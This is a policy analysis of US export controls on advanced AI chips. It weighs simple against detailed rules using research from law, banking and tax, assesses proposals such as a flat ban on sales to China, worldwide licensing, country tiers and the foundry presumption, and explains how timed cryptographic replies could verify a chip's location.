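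Kaplow also warns that neither high spending on compliance nor widespread ignorance of a law proves that the law is too detailed. High spending may mean that the detail matters to many people's decisions. Most drivers know nothing about the rules for transporting hazardous materials, but this does no harm as long as the few companies that carry those materials know the rules well. Similarly, few companies sell AI servers, and most of them can afford specialists, so detailed rules are much easier to justify for these servers than for the cheap components that ended up in Russian weapons.

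But detail in a rule improves behavior only if the government can later tell the different kinds of conduct apart. If it can't, people have no reason to act on the distinction. This is a serious problem for the exception for recommender systems, which is hard to check. A dishonest tenant can just claim the exception, while an honest one bears the cost of documenting it. This objection doesn't apply to performance density.

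Detailed rules can also produce paperwork that doesn't change what people do. Kaplow notes that people who have to report on themselves may gather information only to work out what to report, after they have already decided how to act. Some of the certificates for H200 sales could work this way. A seller that has already agreed to a sale may commission a study of factory capacity only to complete its application.

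### Following the letter of the rule

Kaplow mostly assumes that people either obey a rule or break it. The British legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about a third possibility, "creative compliance", in which companies obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) draws on that work and on her own research into tax.

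One of her examples is British company accounting law in the 1980s. A parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its own accounts if it owned more than half of the subsidiary's equity or controlled who sat on its board. Companies got around both tests with a simple structure. The parent and its bank each took half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent controlled every decision while keeping the debts out of its accounts.

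Parliament replaced the tests in 1989 with a broader one, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures with two equal owners, each of which said it didn't control the business. British employers similarly avoided payroll taxes by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to bonuses paid in anything traded on a recognized exchange, some employers switched to fine wine.

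McBarnet calls precise definitions and thresholds "recipes for avoidance", and Nvidia's A800 and H20 are examples of such avoidance. Kaplow's summary partly supports BIS's response. He accepts that a simple command may need extra detail to stop people from arranging their affairs around it, and adds that the detail can save money overall if it persuades them to stop trying.

### Principles in place of rules

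The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules give more certainty than broad principles when the activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake. He thought principles could give more certainty when the activity is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. Each new rule adds exceptions and boundaries, and well-paid lawyers can use one rule against another until nobody can predict the result.

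In *Thinking Dialectically About Complexity* (2024), Braithwaite's example of a simple case is the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. He writes that this bright-line rule prevents many crashes and that the police can easily see when someone breaks it. He contrasts this with corporate tax and with American nursing homes, whose inspectors had so many rules to check that they couldn't assess any one of them reliably. In the 1990s, Braithwaite and his colleagues compared the more than 500 federal standards for American homes with Australia's 31 broad ones, and found that Australian inspectors agreed with one another surprisingly well.

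His remedy, in *Making tax law more certain*, is for the legislature to state a few binding principles, including one against avoidance, and then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for common transactions. The rules would only illustrate the principles. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the judge would have to follow the principle.

For chips, such a principle might forbid any arrangement whose main purpose is to give a Chinese developer computing power it couldn't get a license to buy. It would have covered the A800 and the large overseas rentals without new thresholds. The EAR already forbids acting with intent to evade its provisions, but BIS didn't use that clause against the A800, which Nvidia sold openly and within the published limits.

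McBarnet is less confident that principles solve the problem. In the 1990s, after nine years and four drafts, Britain's accounting regulators adopted the principle that companies must report the substance of a transaction and not just its legal form. Companies then asked for guidance on particular cases, and some treated the guidance as a new set of rules to work around. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used the principle only once, against a small company. The panel could also override specific rules to stop misleading accounts, but it had never done so against creative compliance. McBarnet thinks the regulators feared losing in court, and that an untested power can frighten people more than one a judge has narrowed.

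BIS faces less risk in court, because companies that depend on its licenses usually settle. It also used a broad power successfully when it stopped sales of the H20 with a private letter. Criminal cases would be harder, because American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. A prosecutor would struggle to convict someone for a sale that violated a rule's purpose but was permitted by its words. A principle would therefore work best for licensing and civil fines against large companies with something to lose, but it would make no difference to a smuggler who already knows he is breaking the law.

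### Simple measures of bank risk

Bank regulation allows a direct comparison between simple and complex measures of whether a bank has enough capital, meaning its owners' money, to absorb losses. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. The complex one first weights each asset by its risk, and large banks may calculate many of those weights with their own statistical models.

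The Bank of England paper *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) tested how well such measures predicted which banks would fail in the global financial crisis. It used pre-crisis data on 116 banks with more than $100 billion in assets each, across 25 countries. The leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived.

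They also built a short decision tree that classifies a bank using up to four questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the bank's leverage ratio is below 4.1 percent. If it is, the tree flags the bank at once. The tree flagged about four in five of the banks that failed, but also about half of those that survived. It did roughly as well as standard statistical models that used more information. In separate simulations, simple methods for setting capital requirements did best when there was little data or when rare, extreme losses mattered most.

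These results concern prediction and don't show that banks obey simple rules more often. They may also make the leverage ratio look better than it is. Most of the countries studied regulated banks by the risk-weighted ratio before the crisis, so banks had a reason to manipulate that ratio and much less reason to manipulate the leverage ratio. Once regulators enforce a leverage ratio, banks can respond by holding riskier assets, since it treats a safe bond and a risky loan alike. *Simple rules for a complex regulatory world*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that complexity encourages this kind of gaming, but the A800 suggests that simple limits do too.

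For the chip controls, the study is most useful for deciding which buyers to inspect. Simple methods did well in the study when there were few past cases to learn from, and BIS has few confirmed cases of AI chip diversion. A short list of questions about a buyer's age, premises and electricity supply might work as well as a complex risk score, and an inspector could explain it to a court. But if the list wrongly flagged half of all honest buyers, an agency with a dozen officers abroad would have far too many to inspect. Smugglers will also change their paperwork as soon as they learn the questions, a problem that did not arise in the study because it used bank balance sheets from 2006.

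### Tax complexity and cheating

Tax is the field with the most research on complexity, partly because no country can avoid some complexity in its tax rules. *Accuracy, Complexity, and the Income Tax* (Kaplow 1998) starts from the widely accepted point that measuring income accurately takes fairly complex rules. The evidence on whether complexity causes cheating is mixed.

Grant Richardson's *Determinants of Tax Evasion* (2006) compared 45 countries and found that tax complexity was the factor most strongly associated with evasion, ahead of education and people's sense of fairness. But the study relied largely on survey ratings, and people who are unhappy with their government might rate both its tax code and their neighbors' honesty poorly. A badly run country could also have complicated taxes and a lot of evasion without one causing the other.

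Forest and Sheffrin (2002), in *Complexity and Compliance*, used a survey of American taxpayers to test one way that complexity might lead to evasion. People who think a complicated system is unfair may feel entitled to cheat. But the taxpayers who found the system complex did not necessarily find it unfair, and Forest and Sheffrin concluded that simplification might do little to deter evasion.

*Complex Tax Incentives* (Abeler and Jäger, 2015) studied honest misunderstanding in a laboratory experiment. Participants worked for pay under either a simple or a complicated set of taxes, designed so that the most profitable amount of work was the same in both. When identical new taxes were added to both systems, people in the complicated one adjusted less, and some ignored the changes altogether. They were as likely to ignore large changes as small ones. This is worrying for export controls, which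 BIS revises every few months, although chip companies have lawyers to read the updates and much more money at stake than the participants had.

Visibility seems to affect compliance much more than complexity does. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated that for 2014 to 2016, Americans failed to report about 1 percent of income when their employer reported it and withheld tax, and 55 percent of income that nobody else reported. Some of this gap reflects other differences, since people whose income nobody else reports often run small businesses and face more complicated rules.

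A Danish experiment avoids much of that problem. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit. The letters increased the income that taxpayers reported themselves, but had no effect on income that others had already reported.

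This fits Becker's model well and supports the view that detection matters most. AI servers ought to be easier to track than cash income, since they are expensive, relatively few, and have serial numbers. But no independent party regularly reports where they are, as employers do for wages. A determined chip buyer can also go through a different reseller or country, whereas a Danish worker can't easily find another employer who will hide his wages.

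### The short list of goods for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of thousands of products to Russia, but many still arrived through third countries. Customs officers and banks had trouble spotting them because export control classifications such as ECCNs depend on technical details that don't appear on most shipping or payment documents.

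BIS responded with the Common High Priority List, which it developed with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The list uses the six-digit customs codes that already appear on trade documents worldwide. By February 2024 it had 50 codes, grouped by their importance to Russian weapons. The top group had only four, all for integrated circuits. A bank clerk in Istanbul who doesn't understand chips can still see that a chip's code is on the list and ask where the chip is going.

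Trade data show that Russia still got most of the goods it wanted. The KSE Institute in Kyiv found in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority "battlefield goods" between January and October 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of critical components fell by 29 percent. Much of the trade had moved to sellers and intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

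That comparison doesn't isolate the list's effect. The allies published and expanded the list during 2023, so some of the imports arrived before it could affect them. The listed goods were also the ones Russia's army needed most, so buyers had the strongest reason to keep looking for them. Imports might have been higher without the list.

Prices suggest that the controls as a whole had an effect. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2023, compared with 9 percent for the same kinds of goods sold to other countries. Russia was getting less for its money even where the value of its imports had recovered.

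Signs of a fall in trade became clearer after December 2023, when President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. A US official later said shipments of high-priority goods from Hong Kong to Russia had dropped 28 percent between January and May 2024. Banks could use the short list to decide which payments to check, and the new threat gave them a reason to do so. It is impossible to say how much either would have achieved alone.

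A short list would suit AI servers better in some ways than the chips Russia uses. Russia can use millions of cheap chips from dozens of manufacturers, and a smuggler can carry thousands of them in a suitcase. A rack of AI servers weighs more than a ton and costs millions of dollars, so both the shipment and the payment are harder to hide. But the customs codes for servers also cover large numbers of ordinary computers, and the codes don't help when smugglers relabel the goods. Threatening banks would also be harder. Chinese buyers can pay through a much larger set of banks and companies, many of which do so much lawful business with the United States that cutting them off would hurt both sides.

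If enforcement makes chips scarcer in China, prices there will rise and smuggling will become more profitable for anyone still willing to do it. In the illustrative example, a price rise of $50,000 per server would increase the operator's gain from $4 million to $6 million. With the penalty still at $30 million, the government would then need a 20 percent chance of punishing the operator to deter it, up from 13.3 percent. B300 servers already sell in China for about twice their American price, so smuggling them can be worthwhile even at considerable risk.

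## Proposals to simplify the rules themselves

Most proposals for simpler chip controls would remove a decision that someone now has to make, such as an exporter's judgment of whether a country is risky or BIS's judgment of each application. Five of the seven ideas below have already appeared in the regulations, but BIS never enforced two of them and kept another in force for only six weeks. There is little direct evidence of how well they work, so the best test is to check each one against the known kinds of evasion.

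### A flat ban on sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. The SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to reject, for 30 months, any license for China to receive chips more powerful than those it could already buy. The bill doesn't seem to have become law.

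A statutory ban would be firmer than the old presumption of denial. Cinelli explained in her 2024 testimony that an applicant can sometimes overcome such a presumption, for instance by accepting a shorter license or reporting regularly on how the buyer uses the item. Under a ban, applicants could not negotiate such terms, and BIS would no longer weigh applications. A ban would also remove the need for certificates about factory capacity and American supply.

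A ban would also help investigators. An H200 in a Shanghai data center may now be there lawfully, so an agent first has to find out whether it was exported under a license. If BIS had never licensed any, the chip's presence there would be good evidence that someone had broken the law. Congress can't fully restore that advantage, because Nvidia has already delivered some licensed chips. But a consistent policy would at least deny future defendants the argument in the Houston case, where the president approved similar sales on the day prosecutors announced the charges.

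Chip makers would bear the cost of a ban, which they argue would give the Chinese market to Huawei and other local suppliers. But Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and the Chinese government limits imports, so a ban might cost less than one would expect from the number of chips approved for export.

A ban on exports to China would do little about smuggling. Most of the documented schemes date from 2023 to 2025, when BIS already expected to refuse licenses for these chips, so smugglers went through third countries. A ban could even make smuggling slightly more profitable, because Chinese companies that can't lawfully order an H200 have more reason to pay a smuggler for one. It also wouldn't affect chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

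### A license for every country

Smugglers need a country to which sellers can ship chips without a license, and requiring a license for exports to every country would leave them none. BIS adopted such a requirement for the most powerful chips and the computers containing them in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but repealed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

Worldwide licensing would remove the destination step from the exporter's checklist, because chips would need a license whether they were going to Malaysia or Germany. BIS would also no longer have to guess which country smugglers will use next. For example, the five-country requirement would have missed the order that a Japanese company allegedly placed on behalf of Megaspeed's backer, but worldwide licensing would have covered it.

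BIS has kept one part of the worldwide approach, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS can therefore add another country to its license list without first extending its authority over chips made in Taiwan.

The main drawback of worldwide licensing is delay for harmless buyers. If it added 15,000 applications a year, an illustrative figure, licensing staff would have about 50% more to review than in 2025. Most of the added applications would come from ordinary cloud companies and universities in friendly countries. Officers who saw mostly harmless applications might also review the dangerous ones less carefully.

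Smugglers could still lie on applications or secretly move servers after delivery. But BIS could fine a reseller in any country for shipping without a license, regardless of what the reseller knew about the final buyer.

No administration would want to review every server going to Canada, so a worldwide requirement needs exceptions. Such exceptions account for most of the AI Diffusion Rule's length.

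### Country tiers and the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, to which BIS would refuse nearly all exports. Most other countries were in the middle tier, with limits on how much computing power they could import.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the main ways for a buyer in the middle tier to get chips:

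- **Small orders:** A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s without a license. The limit was 26,900,000 TPP a year, and dividing that by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 1,699 chips.
- **Country allocation:** Licensed sales came out of a national cap of about 50,000 H100s. The cap was 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, and small orders didn't count toward it.
- **Approved data centers:** An operator that met strict security and reporting conditions could get more.

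The rule was long, but most buyers would have quickly found what it required of them. A university in Chile that wanted 200 H100s was well below the small-order limit and only had to certify its total purchases. A German company building a data center in Germany could use a license exception, and neither buyer needed to understand the national caps.

The answer was harder to work out for large buyers and for companies that operated across tiers. For example, a Polish company with a data center in Berlin couldn't use the exception for German buyers, because Poland was in the middle tier and the Bureau of Industry and Security limited the exception to companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were also in top-tier countries. Even with tiers, exporters therefore still had to research a buyer's owners.

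The caps also gave BIS the new job of tracking chip purchases. According to CSIS, BIS seemed to rely on buyers to report honestly how much of their small-order limit they had used. A buyer that had reached its limit could ask another company to place the next order. Thirty companies in one country could each have bought 1,699 H100s in a year, and none of those 50,970 chips would have counted toward the national cap, even though the total exceeds it.

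CSIS expected the national caps to lead companies to apply before they had a firm order, just to reserve a share, which would have made BIS's running total inaccurate. BIS would also have had to choose between companies when several applied for the last part of a country's allocation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that adding three tiers to its existing country groups A, B, D and E would create "complex compliance challenges" for companies, governments and BIS itself, according to Export Compliance Daily. The association also doubted that BIS could run the system after the administration had cut the agency's budget for the year by 10.5 percent. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Senate Republicans also criticized the rule.

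Allied governments objected mainly to which tier they had been placed in. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods normally move freely among all of them. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The top tier also left out 19 of the United States' 31 NATO allies, slightly fewer than the chip makers' association had counted.

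People who wanted tight controls on China disagreed about the AI diffusion rule. Anthropic, an AI developer, called the rule essential to curbing smuggling in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and asked BIS to strengthen it. Anthropic also wanted a lower limit on small orders, which would have addressed the problem of the thirty companies. It had a commercial interest in the rule, which would have made chips harder for its Chinese competitors to get. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and wants stricter controls, welcomed BIS's decision not to enforce the rule because he thought the rule would hurt American exports to allies.

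When BIS announced that decision in May 2025, it promised a replacement "in the future", according to the law firm Freshfields. The formal repeal came 18 months later and removed most of the rule, including several license exceptions and a new control on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Since the caps never operated, nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling.

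BIS still sorts countries into tiers, but more roughly. Exports to China and other embargoed countries face the strictest treatment, exports to the five new countries and some older groups need licenses, and exports to the rest of the world mostly don't. There are no national caps to track, and BIS uses its existing country groups, as the chip makers wanted. But a smuggler can again choose a destination that doesn't require a license.

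### The 50 percent ownership rule

The Entity List used to cover a listed company and its branches but not its subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them separately. In March 2023 BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS took two more years to add six of Inspur's subsidiaries.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, with its 50 percent test, was meant to end the need for a new rule each time a listed company created another firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that listed companies had been creating these firms to deceive exporters, and that writing a rule for each one used up its staff's time.

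The test can be stated in one sentence, but exporters may not have the data to apply it. BIS told exporters they had an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned the other parties to a sale, and that it could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. It also acknowledged that information on private companies is often limited. The government's combined screening list would no longer be complete, because it wouldn't include the newly restricted subsidiaries.

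Even with perfect data, the arithmetic can be surprising. BIS designed the rule to match the Treasury Department's practice for financial sanctions, which follows ownership through each company in a chain that meets the 50 percent test. Suppose a listed company has an indirect stake in the Malaysian operator through a holding company:

| Listed company's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the operator | Listed company's effective stake | Is the operator restricted? |
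|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 49% | 100% | 49% | No |

In the first case, the holding company meets the test, so its entire 50 percent stake in the operator counts. In the second, the holding company falls just short, so none of its stake counts, even though the listed company's interest in the operator is almost twice as large as in the first case.

A listed company can therefore avoid the rule by selling a small share to a friendly investor. BIS partly anticipated this by treating a large minority stake as a red flag, which means exporters must again judge how suspicious to be. It also asked for comments on a lower threshold. A 25 percent threshold would cover the company in the second case but require exporters to trace many more small shareholders.

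BIS expected companies to adapt easily because they already follow the Treasury's 50 percent rule. That is plausible for a multinational with a screening system, but the Entity List contains different names, so even a company with good ownership data has to check that data again. A small reseller that has never traced a shareholder would have to set up ownership checks for the first time.

For AI chips, the rule would add less than it seems to, since any company with a Chinese parent already needs a license for them. It would matter mostly for joint ventures in which listed companies own half but the ultimate parent is outside China. It wouldn't have stopped the smuggling schemes, which allegedly relied on front companies with no listed owner on paper.

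Squire Patton Boggs reports that, in return for the November 2025 suspension, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China extended several of its own suspensions for two months at the same time, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

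The California exporter therefore doesn't have to apply the 50 percent test to a shipment in December 2026, but it might have to if delivery slips to late January. A company has little reason to invest in tracing owners when the government may give up the rule again in a negotiation.

### The foundry presumption

Many chip designers don't own factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies and may have no contractual right to study the design file. A separate packaging company may then combine several dies into one powerful chip. The foundry can therefore make parts of a restricted AI chip without knowing it.

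The House Select Committee on China says Huawei exploited this in 2023 and 2024 by obtaining millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC through a front company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

In January 2025 BIS responded with a presumption. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS assumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for a data center. This applies to chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, which includes many processors for phones and cars. Under the original rule, the exporter could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

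- The designer was on BIS's approved list, or was an "authorized" designer from Taiwan or a group of mostly allied countries.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirmed the same thing.

BIS used transistors because a foundry can count them more reliably than it can predict a chip's performance. The formula is simple:

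Approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimeter × die area

On a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimeters. For a package with several dies, the exporter adds up their counts. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS doesn't give a figure for 2028 in its explanation, but the 2027 limit presumably continues.

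A transistor count is a crude way to identify data center chips, since even Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion transistors. But Apple is one of the 33 companies on the original list of approved designers, so its foundry doesn't have to count the transistors in its chips. Although the rule fills 24 pages of the Federal Register, the outcome for the companies that order most advanced chips depends on whether they are on the list.

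Smaller chip designers have a harder time with the rules. CSIS warned that a foundry without reliable confirmation could need a license even for a chip well below the performance thresholds. Companies had asked BIS for clearer instructions, and BIS described the result as "objective, bright-line rules". The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) still included a full section of comments and questions about them.

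The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains that transistor counts no longer help overcome it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the countries subject to the license requirement, which include China and the five countries added in November. The change is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay under the limit. Only approved or authorized designers can still overcome the presumption.

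Chinese-owned designers can't qualify for an exemption, so the foundries that make their chips now seem to need a license for every advanced logic chip. In 2025, for example, Xiaomi introduced a phone processor with 19 billion transistors, well under the old transistor limit. On this reading, a foundry would now have to treat it like an AI chip. Such a rule may be simple to enforce, but it covers a large amount of ordinary trade.

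Allied companies could lose business as well. Six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are South Korean, including Samsung, and 이 reports concern that they will get fewer orders from small designers in Southeast Asia. The Federal Register notice of April 2026 gave designers in allied countries until December 31 to apply for approval, after which an applicant keeps its authorized status for only 180 days. If BIS takes longer to decide, the applicant could lose that status.

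BIS's presumption that a die is a 3A090.a chip also restricts shipments only to destinations that require a license. This became a problem when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained a worldwide license requirement. Moolenaar complained that foundries could no longer tell whether they had to check unapproved designers outside China, and suggested that BIS clarify that the requirement still applied. The November rule largely settles this for countries on the license list, but a front company in another country could still receive the dies if it hides its Chinese owner.

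Moving the burden of proof works fairly well at this stage because there are only a few advanced foundries, and all of them want to keep their access to American tools. It would work less well for finished servers, which pass through many small resellers. The foundry presumption also doesn't stop anyone from diverting servers that contain genuine Nvidia chips.

### One control list and one list of barred parties

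Cinelli proposed that Congress authorize a single list of controlled goods and a single list of sanctioned parties. The goods list would combine the Commerce Department's list with those for weapons and nuclear items, and every agency would use the same definitions. She pointed out that several agencies define AI differently.

A single control list would spare exporters from working out which agency controls a product. This can be hard for an aircraft part with both civilian and military versions, but an H100 is clearly on the Commerce Department's list, so AI chip sellers would gain little. Companies would have to reclassify their whole catalogs once, and Congress would have to reconcile laws that attach different exceptions and penalties to each list.

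A single list of barred parties would be more useful, though the government already publishes a combined list for screening. The restrictions still differ from name to name. BIS may block all American items from going to one listed company and only certain kinds from going to another. A merged list would have to keep those differences or apply the strictest restrictions to everyone, which would block some sales that are now lawful.

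Neither list would catch a new front company. Cinelli's proposal for more information sharing could help more. She wanted the government to tell companies what it knows about subsidiaries and about firms half owned by sanctioned parties, which would make the 50 percent rule much easier to follow. BIS has said it may publish guidance on some of these companies, but exporters would still have to look for the rest.

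### Customs codes for controlled chips

American exporters already state a product's ECCN in their export filings, so BIS can search those filings for AI chips. Foreign customs officers and banks usually see only a customs code. The short list of goods for Russia could use existing customs codes, but those codes don't distinguish AI servers from ordinary computers, so governments would need to create new ones.

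Governments can base a customs code on a technical threshold. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of imported AI chips, including the H200, and defined that class by processing performance and memory bandwidth. But the codes that all countries share have only six digits, and governments revise them about every five years. The next edition is due in 2028. Individual countries can add their own digits sooner, so Malaysia and Singapore could create a matching code.

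The exporter would still have to classify the chip, but officials could compare trade records that they can't usefully compare now. Suppose American filings showed 5,000 controlled servers going to Malaysia in a year, and Malaysian records showed 4,000 arriving and 600 leaving for Hong Kong. The missing 1,000 might only be late or misrecorded, but BIS would know where to start asking, and the 600 sent to Hong Kong would be an obvious lead.

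A new code for AI servers would burden lawful traders very little. A smuggler could still declare the servers under the old code for ordinary computers, much as the defendants in Houston allegedly relabeled their chips. The declared value might expose the smuggler, since few ordinary computers cost $280,000 each, but that clue is available without a new code.

### How the seven compare

The proposals that would cover the most smuggling routes would also affect the most lawful buyers. Less burdensome proposals would mainly help people who already want to comply, or officials who are already looking for smuggling.

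| Proposal | Main backers | Decision it removes | Main cost to lawful trade | Evasion it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban for China | Sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act | Whether a sale meets the H200 terms | Lost sales in China | Smuggling through third countries, and rentals |
| Worldwide license | BIS in 2025 | Whether the destination needs a license | Delays for buyers in friendly countries | False applications, and secret moves after delivery |
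| Country tiers with caps | BIS in 2025, Anthropic | Whether small or allied buyers need a license | Limits on large buyers in most countries | Small orders split among many companies |
| 50 percent rule | BIS, which has suspended it | Whether a subsidiary counts as separate from its listed parent | Research into owners | Stakes of 49 percent, and hidden owners |
| Foundry presumption | BIS, House Select Committee on China | Whether a foundry can trust a designer's description | Licenses for ordinary chips from unapproved designers | Diversion of finished servers |
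| Merged lists | Cinelli | Which agency's list to check | One-time reclassification | New front companies |
| Customs codes | Adapted from the Russia list | Whether a declared shipment contains controlled chips, for customs officers and banks | Very little | False codes, and rentals |

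## Proposals to make chips and buyers easier to check

BIS could catch more smugglers without changing any threshold or country list if it knew where chips were after delivery. Export filings don't show this, and BIS can visit only a small share of buyers.

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten verification methods that they think companies or the government could introduce within about a year. They considered three kinds of opponent: organizations linked to a foreign state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers who exist mainly to smuggle. A rating of "high" means all three would find the method hard to evade, while "low" means one opponent with moderate resources could defeat it.

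| Method | What it checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies from the chip | Location | New | High | Not invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspections by fixed camera | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
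| Video tours that an auditor directs | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing of shipping documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Stricter customer checks | Buyer | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Buyer | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
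| Audits of rented computing power | Use | New | Medium | Relatively invasive |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgment, not test results. The "high" rating for on-site inspections looks generous, given the replica servers in the Super Micro case.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
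2. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key.

The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The time limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fiber, and the signal has to go both ways:

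Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A chip that replies in 10 ms must be within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, and a signal through fiber would take at least 25 ms to get there and back. A chip that replies in 10 ms therefore can't be in Shenzhen, and the fast reply is good evidence that it is where it should be. A 40 ms reply could come from Shenzhen or from Malaysia over a slow network, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

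The time limit for replies has to be much shorter near China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland, so a landmark there would need replies in under 2 ms to rule out that a chip is on the mainland. Even then, the check shows only the chip's general area, not which data center in a city holds it or who is renting it.

### What it would cost and who has built it

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. At the price in the Lui case, $12.5 million would buy about 45 servers. The annual estimate doesn't include the cost of investigating chips that fail to reply.

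Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Nvidia has gone further with Fleet Intelligence, which it presented as an optional tool for data center operators to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and performance. The software can also estimate a chip's location. Nvidia says that customers choose whether to use location verification and that the software isn't a kill switch, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

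Smugglers' customers won't use the software voluntarily, so it would help BIS only if its use became a condition of sale or of a license. Its coverage is also incomplete, because Nvidia offers attestation, the cryptographic check of a chip's identity, on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper family. That leaves out the H100s and H200s in several of the smuggling cases. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend some form of the check to Hopper.

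### What a timed reply can miss

A chip can't reply until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so the landmark servers can't detect a diversion before then. Many smugglers move AI servers while they are still in boxes. BIS could limit how long a diversion goes undetected by requiring a first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery. It would still learn of a diversion only after the AI servers had gone, but it would no longer have to wait for a tip or an inspection.

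An opponent can also interfere with the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed lines could make a chip seem closer to an approved place, and that someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its readings. A stolen key would let another machine answer for the chip. They propose registering every chip to a site and putting many landmarks near places where diversion is likely. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links, since signals travel about 300 km per millisecond through air. The 10 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km of Kuala Lumpur, which still rules out Shenzhen.

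Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the system only needs to be tamper-evident, not unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors take the same approach. A determined government may be able to open a sealed container, but inspectors can see that it has done so.

That standard works only if someone follows up on the broken seals. If there were a million controlled chips abroad and 1 percent missed a check for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a network kept off the internet, BIS would get 10,000 false alarms. That is more than five times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025. BIS would need a second check that takes little staff time before sending anyone to look.

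Even with these weaknesses, timed replies would have made one alleged deception involving empty replica servers much harder, because a replica has no secret key and can't sign a reply.

### A chip registry and random return requests

One possible second check is to ask the owner to present the chip for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald, building on an earlier proposal by Grunewald and Tim Fist, suggest that BIS keep a registry of serial numbers and owners and pick chips from it at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each one by an established carrier to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it.

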